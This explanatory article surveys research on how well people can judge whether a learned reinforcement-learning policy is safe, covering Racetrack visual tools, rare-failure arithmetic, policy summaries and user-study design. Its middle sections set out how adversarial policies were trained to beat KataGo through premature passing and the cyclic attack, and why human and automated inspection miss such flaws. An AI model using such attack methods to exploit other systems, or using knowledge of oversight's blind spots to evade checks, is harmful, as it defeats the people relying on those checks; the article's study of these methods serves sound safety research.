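# Can people judge whether a learned AI policy is safe? What user studies of human assessment show

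## What a learned policy is and what an assessor has to judge

A learned policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation a machine may meet, and it comes from training rather than from a programmer. It can steer a car, balance a robot or suggest a drug dose. It is usually stored as a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Before a policy is deployed, engineers, doctors or other people who know the task often examine its behaviour and judge whether it seems fit to use. Researchers have built visual tools to help these assessors and run user studies to measure how often they are right.

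Most of the policies in this research come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to increase its total score.

### A car near a wall

The *state* of a car driving on a grid is the information that describes its situation at one moment, here its position and velocity. The *state space* is the set of all states in which the policy may have to act, and it gets large quickly. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, uses a driving benchmark whose largest tested map has 606 free cells. With 121 possible velocities in each cell, a single car alone on the track has 73,326 states. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, by Gros, Groß and colleagues, adds other traffic to the same kind of grid, and the number of states grows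 exponentially with the number of vehicles.

An *action* is a move the car can make. Racetrack has nine, but accelerate, keep speed and brake are enough here. The *policy* maps each state to one of these actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes policies that instead give probabilities over actions, so the same state can lead to different behaviour on different runs.

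The *reward* is a number the designers assign to each step, such as 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting the wall and 0 for everything else. Many training methods also multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

A *Q-value* is the policy's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the network outputs Q-values of −80 for accelerating, 10 for keeping the same speed and 60 for braking. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so the car brakes.

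Simple arithmetic can produce such numbers. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the road is icy. If braking always keeps the car on the track and brings it to the goal ten steps later, braking is worth 100 × 0.95^10, or about 60. Keeping speed would reach the goal in eight steps, which is worth about 66. But if the car slides into the wall 34 times in 100, the expected value drops to 0.66 × 66 − 0.34 × 100, or about 10. Accelerating saves one more step but crashes the car 88 times in 100, so its expected value is about −80.

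A real network only approximates these values. In Q-learning, the training method behind the Racetrack policies, each step of experience shifts the old estimate a little way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the size of the shift, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. Because the target itself contains an estimate, errors can compound. Rewards in the Racetrack work ranged from −100 to 100, yet Groß and colleagues found Q-values below −1,500 in the trained networks. So when an assessor sees a Q-value of 60, that estimate may be badly wrong.

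A *trace* is the record of each state and action in one run, from the start until the car reaches the goal or the wall. On an icy road, another run from the same start may end differently.

### Safe, plausible, free of weak spots

Groß and colleagues asked participants in their Racetrack study to inspect a policy for safety, plausibility and possible weak spots. A policy can rate well on one of these criteria and poorly on another.

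Whether a policy is safe depends on its outcomes. Under the strict definition in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), a navigating robot's policy is safe if no run from any permitted starting state ever reaches a collision. A policy that never moves the robot can meet this definition. Looser definitions allow a small probability of failure. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) reports that research on robots that learn from demonstrations has no universal definition of safety and has mostly measured task success. Someone therefore has to tell the assessor which outcomes count as failures.

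A policy's behaviour is plausible if it makes sense to a person who knows the task. Searching for weak spots is more specific, because the assessor has to list the states in which the policy does badly. Engineers can then use that list for retraining.

A policy that slows the car to a crawl before every bend and wanders across the track, but never touches a wall, is safe even though it looks absurd. The Racetrack work contains similar real examples. On a map with several goal lines, one policy made the car set off backwards towards a distant goal, although others were closer, because it happened to find the distant one first early in training. Another policy, from a training run with a different random seed, generally headed for the nearest goal but left the car standing still in certain positions, which are weak spots even though a stationary car hits nothing.

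Another policy might drive like a competent human everywhere except in one corner. If the car enters that corner from the left at speed three, the policy keeps that speed and the car hits the wall. Anyone who watches a dozen ordinary drives will see good driving. An assessor who goes by appearances would therefore reject the safe policy and pass the dangerous one. Odd behavior can still be a useful clue, as the backwards start was to an accident of training, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is dangerous.

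### Why researchers ask people at all

Running a policy many times and averaging the reward can hide a rare failure. If a car earns 100 on 999 drives and −100 on one, the average is still 99.8. Agreement with an expert can mislead in the same way. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes in the ice, in which a policy copies the expert in every state but one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it can still play poorly. Simulated games would expose that flaw fairly soon if the bad state lies on a common route, but rarer flaws take longer to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five simulated driving agents on random tracks and found that the first crash took between 200 and 2,700 episodes on average, depending on the agent.

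A deeper problem is that the reward may leave out what matters, and a high score is then poor evidence of safety. If a designer rewards progress but not passenger comfort, for example, the car can end up lurching. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions to compare a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine functions they could score, seven gave the crash the higher total. They also calculated the crash rate above which each function would rank driving below staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one of the functions came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

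Human judgement was already part of reward design. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until training produced a policy that satisfied them. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards beyond the manual checks that Knox's group had proposed. It called one of those checks impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

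The remaining option is formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a policy has a given property. Marzari and colleagues report that the methods are mature for a single decision. For example, when the car is near the wall, a verifier would check whether any distance reading within a small margin of sensor error makes the network choose to accelerate. In the worst case, even this check can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

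Sequences of decisions are much harder to verify. Every action changes the next state, so the verifier has to model the car and the road together, and the safety margins it must allow for uncertainty widen as the sequence gets longer. Checking each decision separately isn't enough, because small errors can add up to a crash even when the policy passes at every step. Groß and colleagues call full verification over all states "exceedingly hard". Statistical model checking is a compromise that simulates many runs and estimates the probability of a violation, with a stated margin of error. The version for neural policies described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) needs a formal, executable model of the task, which many real tasks lack. All of these methods check only the properties that someone has thought to specify.

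Groß and colleagues conclude that engineers must be able to look at the behaviour for themselves. This assumes that people who look will notice what the tests and proofs miss. A state space that is too large for a verifier is just as large for a human viewer. The visual approach might still work because people find it natural to organise the space by position and speed, so an engineer can go straight to the sharp corners and narrow passages. Whether that is enough has to be tested empirically.

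### Who judges, and what they judge

A *domain expert* has professional knowledge of the task, such as an intensive-care doctor's knowledge of treating patients. A *machine-learning expert* knows how training works and what a Q-value is. A *layperson* has neither kind of knowledge. The two kinds of expertise vary independently, and most people have more of one than the other. In the study behind *MyoInteract* (2026), a tool for simulating computer users' movements, eight of the twelve participants were novices in reinforcement learning and nine in biomechanical modelling, but only four in cognitive modelling.

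People's backgrounds affect what they want to see. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study in which 36 people of mixed expertise examined a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. The machine-learning experts preferred to see the system's intermediate steps, and the others preferred a simplified model of the whole. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better.

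Studies often test people other than a tool's intended users. Gros and colleagues describe domain experts who inspect a policy at design time and either certify it or identify its shortcomings, but their 68 participants were students recruited on campus. Groß and colleagues write about certification engineers; their 20 participants all knew about policies and neural network training. The match is better in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which proposes explanations for people who are not AI experts and tested them with 70 participants from an online panel. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) used separate studies for experts and laypeople. Dermatology professionals diagnosed skin disease in one, and 104 laypeople, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack in the other.

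How much this matters depends on what participants are asked to judge. Students can recognise a car in a grid world hitting a wall as well as traffic engineers can, but they can't tell whether an unusual drug dose is a blunder or a reasonable response to a difficult patient. Results from students should therefore generalise least well on questions of plausibility.

What people are asked to judge also varies. In the dermatology study, the model gave a second opinion, and the doctor had the case in front of her and could overrule it immediately. An assessor who approves a whole policy before use has to judge how it will behave in states that nobody has examined, and may not be present when those states occur. Success at the first task is weak evidence of ability at the second, because a doctor who correctly rejects one bad recommendation has not shown that she could predict which patients would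 receive bad ones.

### What the assessor looks at

*Video and trace views* replay individual runs, either as video or as a path on a map with the actions marked. Several participants in the *MyoInteract* study called video an intuitive way to understand how well a policy performs. These comments are impressions of the view, and measuring how accurately people judge a policy with it would require comparing their judgments with correct answers.

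*State-space maps* show many states at once. A map of the grid might have an arrow in each cell to show the action the policy would choose there at a given speed, or a colour to show the number of near-crashes. The assessor can scan for odd patches and then open a trace that starts from one of them.

When a policy takes images as input, *saliency maps* highlight the parts of the image that most affected an action. One common technique blurs a small patch, measures how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the image. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps for single actions and ten on visual analysis of whole policies.

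*Policy summaries* reduce hours of behaviour to a few clips or situations. Some methods use Q-values to choose them and favour *critical states*, in which the policy rates one action far above the others, as it does when the car brakes near the wall. These methods therefore give no priority to a state where the network wrongly gives all three actions about the same value, however close the car is to the wall.

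*Counterfactual states* are altered versions of a situation in which the policy would have acted differently. If the car keeps its speed when the wall is moved three cells back, this suggests that the distance to the wall drove the decision. The alteration has to make sense. Saulières reproduces a case from the video game Ms. Pac-Man in which a method meant to generate a state where the policy would turn left instead of right produced a picture with no Ms. Pac-Man in it.

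## How much behaviour must be seen to find a rare failure

Each of these views shows an assessor a limited number of situations, which may not include a rare failure. Elementary probability gives the chance that they do, and even a perfectly attentive viewer cannot be expected to find the failure more often than that.

### The chance of seeing a failure at all

Let p be the probability that a policy fails in one run, and n the number of independent runs the assessor watches. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

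1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the car on the grid hits the wall in 1% of its drives and an engineer watches 30 of them. She has a 26% chance of seeing at least one crash. She would need to watch about 300 drives to have a 95% chance.

The rarer a failure is, the more episodes a person must watch to see it, in proportion. One of the driving agents that Uesato and colleagues tested took 2,700 episodes on average to crash for the first time. Someone who watched 30 episodes would have about a 1% chance of seeing that agent crash. For a 95% chance, they would have to watch about 8,100 episodes, which is 135 hours of video if each episode lasts a minute.

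Viewers also miss some of the failures they are shown. If the engineer notices only 80% of the crashes, the effective failure rate drops from 1% to 0.8%, and her chance of noticing at least one in 30 drives drops from 26% to about 21%. If she misses crashes at random, more viewing makes up for this, and with 300 drives her chance is 91%. But if one viewer in five doesn't recognise a certain kind of failure, such as an unsuitable drug dose, those viewers will miss it however long they watch, and the average chance of detection can't exceed 80%.

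An assessor who has seen no failures still has to work out how bad the policy might be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing n runs without a failure, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For an engineer who has watched 30 drives without a crash, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%), so she can't rule out a policy that crashes almost one time in ten. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, she would need 3,000 drives without a crash.

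This limit applies even to impressive records. ELF OpenGo, a program for the board game Go, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, calculated that this record shows only that its win rate against such players is above about 83%. The rule of three, which is slightly less strict than the bound they used, would give 85%.

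This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty drives from the same starting point on a dry road may be nearly identical. The failure rate also depends on both the policy and its surroundings. The car with one bad corner never fails in demonstrations that enter the corner from the right, and even a million of those would give no information about entering from the left. If someone else can influence which situations arise, as an opponent in a game can, the failure rate can rise from almost zero to almost 100% with no change in the policy.

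### Choosing what to show

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) point out in *ASQ-IT* that a viewer's attention span is very limited, so a system that explains a policy through clips has to select them carefully. Selection tries to raise p, the chance that a clip contains a failure, without changing n, the number of clips. If a selection rule raises the share of clips containing a failure from 1% to 10%, thirty clips have a 96% chance of including at least one. A rule that instead makes failures ten times rarer cuts the chance to 3%, which is worse than picking clips at random.

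The best-known rule comes from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018. It scores the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over all the actions available in that state. For the car near the wall, with Q-values of −80, 10 and 60, the importance is 140. On an open stretch of road the three values might be 55, 58 and 60, which gives an importance of 5. HIGHLIGHTS would show the viewer the wall and skip the open road, on the reasoning that the choice of action matters most where a bad one costs most. Methods of this family also compare states for similarity, according to Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, so that a summary contains diverse situations as well as important ones.

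The rule's weakness is that it relies on Q-values from the network under inspection. Suppose the car approaches a corner where only braking will prevent a crash, but training never covered this corner at this speed. The network gives 57 for accelerating, 60 for keeping speed and 58 for braking. The policy keeps speed and the car crashes, yet the state's importance is only 3, lower than that of the open road. If the network had instead given −80 for braking, the state would have ranked near the top and the viewer would have seen the crash. A few wild estimates, like those in the Racetrack networks, could also fill a summary with harmless states.

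A summary that shows no failures is also hard to interpret. The rule of three requires a random sample, so good behaviour in thirty hand-picked clips doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Lage and colleagues instead summarised a policy with the examples from which a viewer could best reconstruct the rest of it. This requires a model of how viewers generalise, and they used two. In one, the viewer infers what the agent wants and works out what it would do elsewhere. In the other, the viewer expects the agent to repeat whatever it did in similar states. In simulations on a grid world, a small version of Pac-Man and a simulated HIV treatment, reconstruction generally worked best when they used the same model to choose the summary and to interpret it. This criterion is useful for showing what a policy normally does, but much less so for finding a rare flaw, because a summary that leaves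 out the one bad state still allows a nearly perfect reconstruction of everything else.

ASQ-IT, a system built by Amitai and colleagues, lets viewers choose which clips of an agent to watch. They use drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The software translates these choices into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and retrieves the matching clips from a library of recorded runs. The version for a highway simulation allows 30,000 queries. In the arcade game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road and a river, the researchers noticed that their agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A viewer who notices this can ask for every clip in which the frog hops back although the road ahead is free. Viewers can easily follow up a suspicion this way, but they need to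 have one first, and no query can find a failure that never occurred in the recorded runs.

If the state space is small enough, people can be shown everything a policy would do, rather than a selection. The single car on the racetrack would need only 121 maps, one for each velocity, and later experiments test how well people read maps of this kind. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to show.

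### Searching for failures by machine

A program can check far more runs than a person can, if someone has defined failure in a way the program can detect. Statistical model checking runs the policy many times to estimate how often it fails. Automated search looks for failures directly, for example by training a second policy that is rewarded when the first one fails.

Wang and colleagues studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by enclosing it completely. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also looks ahead through possible continuations, and Go programmers measure this search in *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate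 that KataGo plays better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

Their attacking program, the *adversary*, played against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could enter any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but had no access to the numbers inside it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

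The first weakness found was close to a technicality. A Go player with no useful move left may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead by creating positions where KataGo passed too early. KataGo made this mistake in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network always put the chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. These positions would probably have received low importance scores, since a player who is 135 points ahead can waste almost any move and still win.

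Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against premature passing. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, so they ran the search again and found a more serious attack, called the *cyclic attack*. The new adversary sets up a small group of stones, lures KataGo into building a ring around it, then surrounds and captures the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo passes up many chances to save its stones. For most of the game, its network estimates its probability of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

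This adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, which is far above human level, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it had not become good at Go.

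People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the same pattern without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a public Go server, and he also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other players later used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including ELF OpenGo, whose 20–0 record against professionals had not revealed the weakness.

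### What happened when the developers knew about the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network playing at just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

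Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a study from an overlapping group. The first was a later KataGo network with more of the same training. The second was a KataGo network that they put through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a winning strategy and the defender then trained against it. The third was a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual type. All three resisted the original attack fairly well. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence, and these won with further variants of the cyclic attack.

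| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Extra training from known cyclic positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of the usual network | 78% |

The nine-round defence also shows why a failed search is weak evidence of safety. Two of the attackers trained against it won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. A team that had stopped there could easily have concluded that enough look-ahead made the program safe. A third attacker, trained for longer than its predecessors in the nine rounds, then won 42% at 65,536 visits. Progress during a search is also an unreliable guide to what the search will find later. The original cyclic adversary improved very little for a few hundred days of processor time and then abruptly found a strategy that worked. There is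 no equivalent of the rule of three for a failed search, because the result depends on how good the searcher was.

KataGo has since gained a transformer-based network design. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights with the new design in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That claim is about ordinary analysis, and given how the vision transformer fared, the change of architecture alone is no reason to think that the cyclic weakness has gone.

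### What years of expert play did and did not reveal

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Few learned policies have had so much attention from people who know the task so well, and the flaw was simple enough for an expert to pick up from game records.

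KataGo's failure rate was 97% against an opponent that steered towards the ring. Given the formula, the likely explanation is that the pattern presumably arose so rarely in ordinary games that even an enormous n didn't reveal it, though nobody has measured that rate. The players' skill was probably not the main obstacle, because skill mainly helps a viewer recognise a failure once it occurs.

But most of these players weren't inspecting KataGo, so this wasn't a failed inspection. They used it to find the best move, and anyone who found one of its moves odd had good reason to doubt their own judgment rather than the move. Some may have seen a ring collapse and thought no more of it.

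People found failures more easily once they knew where to look. Online players found new arrangements of the cyclic pattern, and KataGo's developer added them to the training positions. Pelrine then copied several of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues had trained. One variant, with an especially large ring, worked on his third attempt against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Another took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He couldn't reproduce a third, unrelated attack at 256 visits or more, probably because it depends on balancing KataGo's look-ahead across the whole board more finely than a human can. The cyclic variants look much the same to a person, and Tseng and colleagues think that someone who can beat one could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo's network did not generalise between them nearly as well. An expert who has seen one example of a flaw may therefore be quite good at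 finding similar ones, even those that remain after retraining on that example.

A more recent match comes closer to deliberate study by an expert. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after months of preparation, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap in his favour and began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as calling victory in an even game "currently impossible". Neither report mentions a cyclic attack, and both describe a cautious third game in which he concentrated on territory. Afterwards he named a weakness in KataGo's style, that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, but said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on the same terms. Because he had a handicap and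 was playing to win, not to expose faults, these three games are weak evidence about what an expert could find.

An experiment would settle the question by giving strong players the unpatched KataGo, telling them it has a losing pattern and counting how many find it. Neither Wang's group nor Tseng's ran this experiment.

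## How user studies of policy assessment are designed and scored

The missing KataGo experiment would be easy to score, because Wang's group had already shown that the losing pattern exists. In most studies, researchers have to establish for themselves which policies are faulty before they recruit anyone, and design a task that turns a participant's opinion into something they can score.

### Finding a correct answer

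*Ground truth* is the correct answer researchers use to score a participant's judgement. The most direct way to get one is to plant a flaw. For example, researchers could train two otherwise identical cars, one with part of its distance sensor disabled. They would then know which car is defective, but would still have to check that the defect changes its driving. Planted flaws may also differ from accidental ones. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to use planted flaws but concede that real systems also fail in ways that are hard to reproduce on purpose, such as errors in data processing.

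Studies can also train several policies on different rewards and ask participants which reward each one is pursuing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did this with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One of their agents was rewarded for losing lives as fast as possible. The researchers know each agent's reward for certain, but the agent's behaviour may not reflect it. Towers and colleagues saw agents make moves that were poor for their own goals, so a participant who interprets such a move sensibly may give the wrong answer.

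To score judgments of safety, researchers can use statistical model checking to estimate a crash rate for each state, but they then have to choose a cut-off. If they call a state dangerous when more than 10% of runs from it crash, a participant who calls a state with a 9% rate dangerous is marked wrong.

Researchers cannot use simulation to determine whether a policy is plausible. They can instead ask a panel of people who know the task and treat the majority view as correct. If an intensive-care doctor disagrees with the panel about an unusual drug dose, her answer is scored as wrong even if she is right.

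A study can also do without a trained model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated wavy curves, hid a peak or a valley in each one, and presented the two classes as an AI's decisions. Coloured highlighting showed participants which part of the curve the decision supposedly rested on. Because the researchers had written the rule behind the decisions, they could move the highlighting off target by an exact amount and measure the effect. The drawback of this control is that the experiment doesn't show how far off target real explanation methods are.

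### Choosing a task

The simplest task shows the participant one state and asks whether the car will crash. The researchers have already found the state, so the task measures only whether people recognise danger when shown it. In a search task, participants get a visual tool and a time limit and have to find the failures themselves. They may miss a failure because they never opened the right part of the map, or because they opened it and saw nothing wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also separates access to the relevant cues from the ability to notice them. Researchers can tell which problem occurred if their software logs the states each participant opened.

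In a comparison task, participants judge which of two policies is better. Researchers can score the answers without an agreed cut-off for safety, since a measured difference in crash rates is enough. But participants who correctly rank two dangerous driving policies might still approve the better one.

In prediction tasks, participants say what the policy will do next or what goal it is pursuing. Researchers can run the policy to find the next action, so these tasks are easy to mark. But a participant can correctly predict that a car will keep its speed into a bend without realising that it will then hit the wall.

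Asking participants whether they would deploy a policy comes closest to the real decision. Their answer depends on their tolerance for risk as well as how safe they think the policy is, because two people who agree that a car crashes on 2% of its drives may disagree about whether that is acceptable. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating an acceptable failure rate in the instructions.

In a repair task, participants change the policy or its training, and the researchers measure the improvement. A participant who diagnoses the fault correctly but can't program will score badly.

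### Who takes part

Many researchers who propose ways of explaining AI never test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases suggesting human testing. The researchers read those and found that 128 had actually done it, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

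That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user interview" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues reply to such doubts that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. For reinforcement learning, though, surveys of individual papers put the share at a little over a fifth. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 works, and Towers and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found them in 16 of 74.

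Common participants are students and crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study of *xSRL* (2024), a method of explaining how a policy handles risk, had 270 participants, drawn from second-year students and Prolific workers. Domain experts are harder to find, and Suh and colleagues found several papers with only two or three. Thirteen of the 128 papers they reviewed didn't give the number of participants. Many papers also left out the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, so a reader can't tell whether the people who praised a tool were colleagues of its inventors.

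Sessions with crowd workers tend to be short. In one experiment from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants spent an average of seven minutes answering 24 questions and filling in questionnaires, and were paid two dollars. Someone certifying a real policy would presumably take much longer and be held accountable for mistakes. To catch people who click at random, Buçinca and colleagues included common-sense questions, such as what colour the sky is, and discarded the answers of 17 of 200 participants.

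### Comparison groups, order and numbers

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that every study include a condition without an explanation, which shows how well people do by guessing. In a second experiment, Buçinca and colleagues used two such baselines. Participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Those who worked alone got 46% of the answers right, those given an AI's recommendation got 68%, and those given a recommendation and an explanation got 74%. The explanation added six points, but without the recommendation-only group it would have appeared to add 28.

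Random assignment makes the groups in a study comparable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations of an agent's failures and 33 to receive none.

Researchers can instead show every participant all the conditions. This requires fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison, but practice and tiredness can distort the results. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants see the conditions in one order and half in the other. Counterbalancing doesn't work well when participants search for a single planted flaw, because someone who has found it with one tool can't look for it afresh with another. Researchers then need separate groups or a different flaw for each tool.

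The number of participants determines how small an effect a study can detect. For two groups of n people whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, a common one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

2.49 × σ × √(2/n)

Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points and planned for 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. To detect half that difference, they would have needed four times as many people.

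Even a carefully planned study may be inconclusive. Baer and colleagues published their analysis plan before collecting any data, and it included a test of whether they could rule out a fall in accuracy of 10 points or more. Scores in two of their four groups then varied more than they had assumed. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with highlighting that was 15% off target than with exact highlighting, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Because they couldn't rule out a 10-point fall, they called the result inconclusive, though a less careful team might have reported that the error made no difference.

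The number of policies also matters. If 200 people inspect one car that handles one corner badly, the study gives a precise estimate of how often people find that fault. It gives almost no information about how often they would find other faults, even with more participants.

### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

An assessor's *hit rate* is the share of faulty policies that she calls faulty, and her *false alarm rate* is the share of sound policies that she calls faulty. Researchers need both numbers, because someone who calls every policy faulty has a perfect hit rate.

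Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the simplest version of the theory, each policy gives the assessor a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and she raises the alarm if the impression passes her threshold. Impressions vary along a bell curve, with a higher average for faulty policies than for sound ones. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

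d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. An assessor with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1.68, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The position of the threshold is the *criterion*:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the assessor is reluctant to call a policy faulty, and a negative c means that she does so readily. Three invented assessors show why it helps to separate the two measures:

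| Assessor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Share of alarms that are right if 5% of policies are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 17% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 9% |
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 34% |

All three assessors can tell faulty policies from sound ones about equally well, but the lenient assessor misses half the faulty policies and the suspicious one rejects half the sound ones.

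The last column shows what happens when faulty policies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 policies are faulty, the neutral assessor catches 40 of them. She also rejects 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of her 230 rejections are correct. When half the policies were faulty, 80% of her rejections were correct, with the same skill. Engineers may start to ignore an assessor's rejections if most of them are wrong.

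Rarity can also change the hit rate. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an early experiment on visual search, where people look for a target among distractors, found that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in criterion and note that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target. These experiments didn't involve learned policies, but if the effect carries over, a study in which half the cases are faulty will overstate how many faults the same people would catch at work.

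The design of a tool can also move the criterion, and accuracy scores may not reveal it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw an AI's recommendations and people who worked without AI, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as open to this bias as novices. That goes further than their evidence, because even their most knowledgeable participants were laypeople recruited online.

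### Chance, confidence and agreement

Researchers also have to compare accuracy with chance. A participant who guesses between "safe" and "unsafe" is right half the time if the cases are balanced, and one who guesses among four goals is right a quarter of the time. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing in the first case but twice the chance level in the second. Averages can also hide differences between participants. When the highlighting was exact, participants in Baer and colleagues' study correctly predicted an average of 69% of the supposed AI's decisions, against a chance level of 50%. Hardly anyone scored near that average, because some people had largely worked out the rule while others were still guessing.

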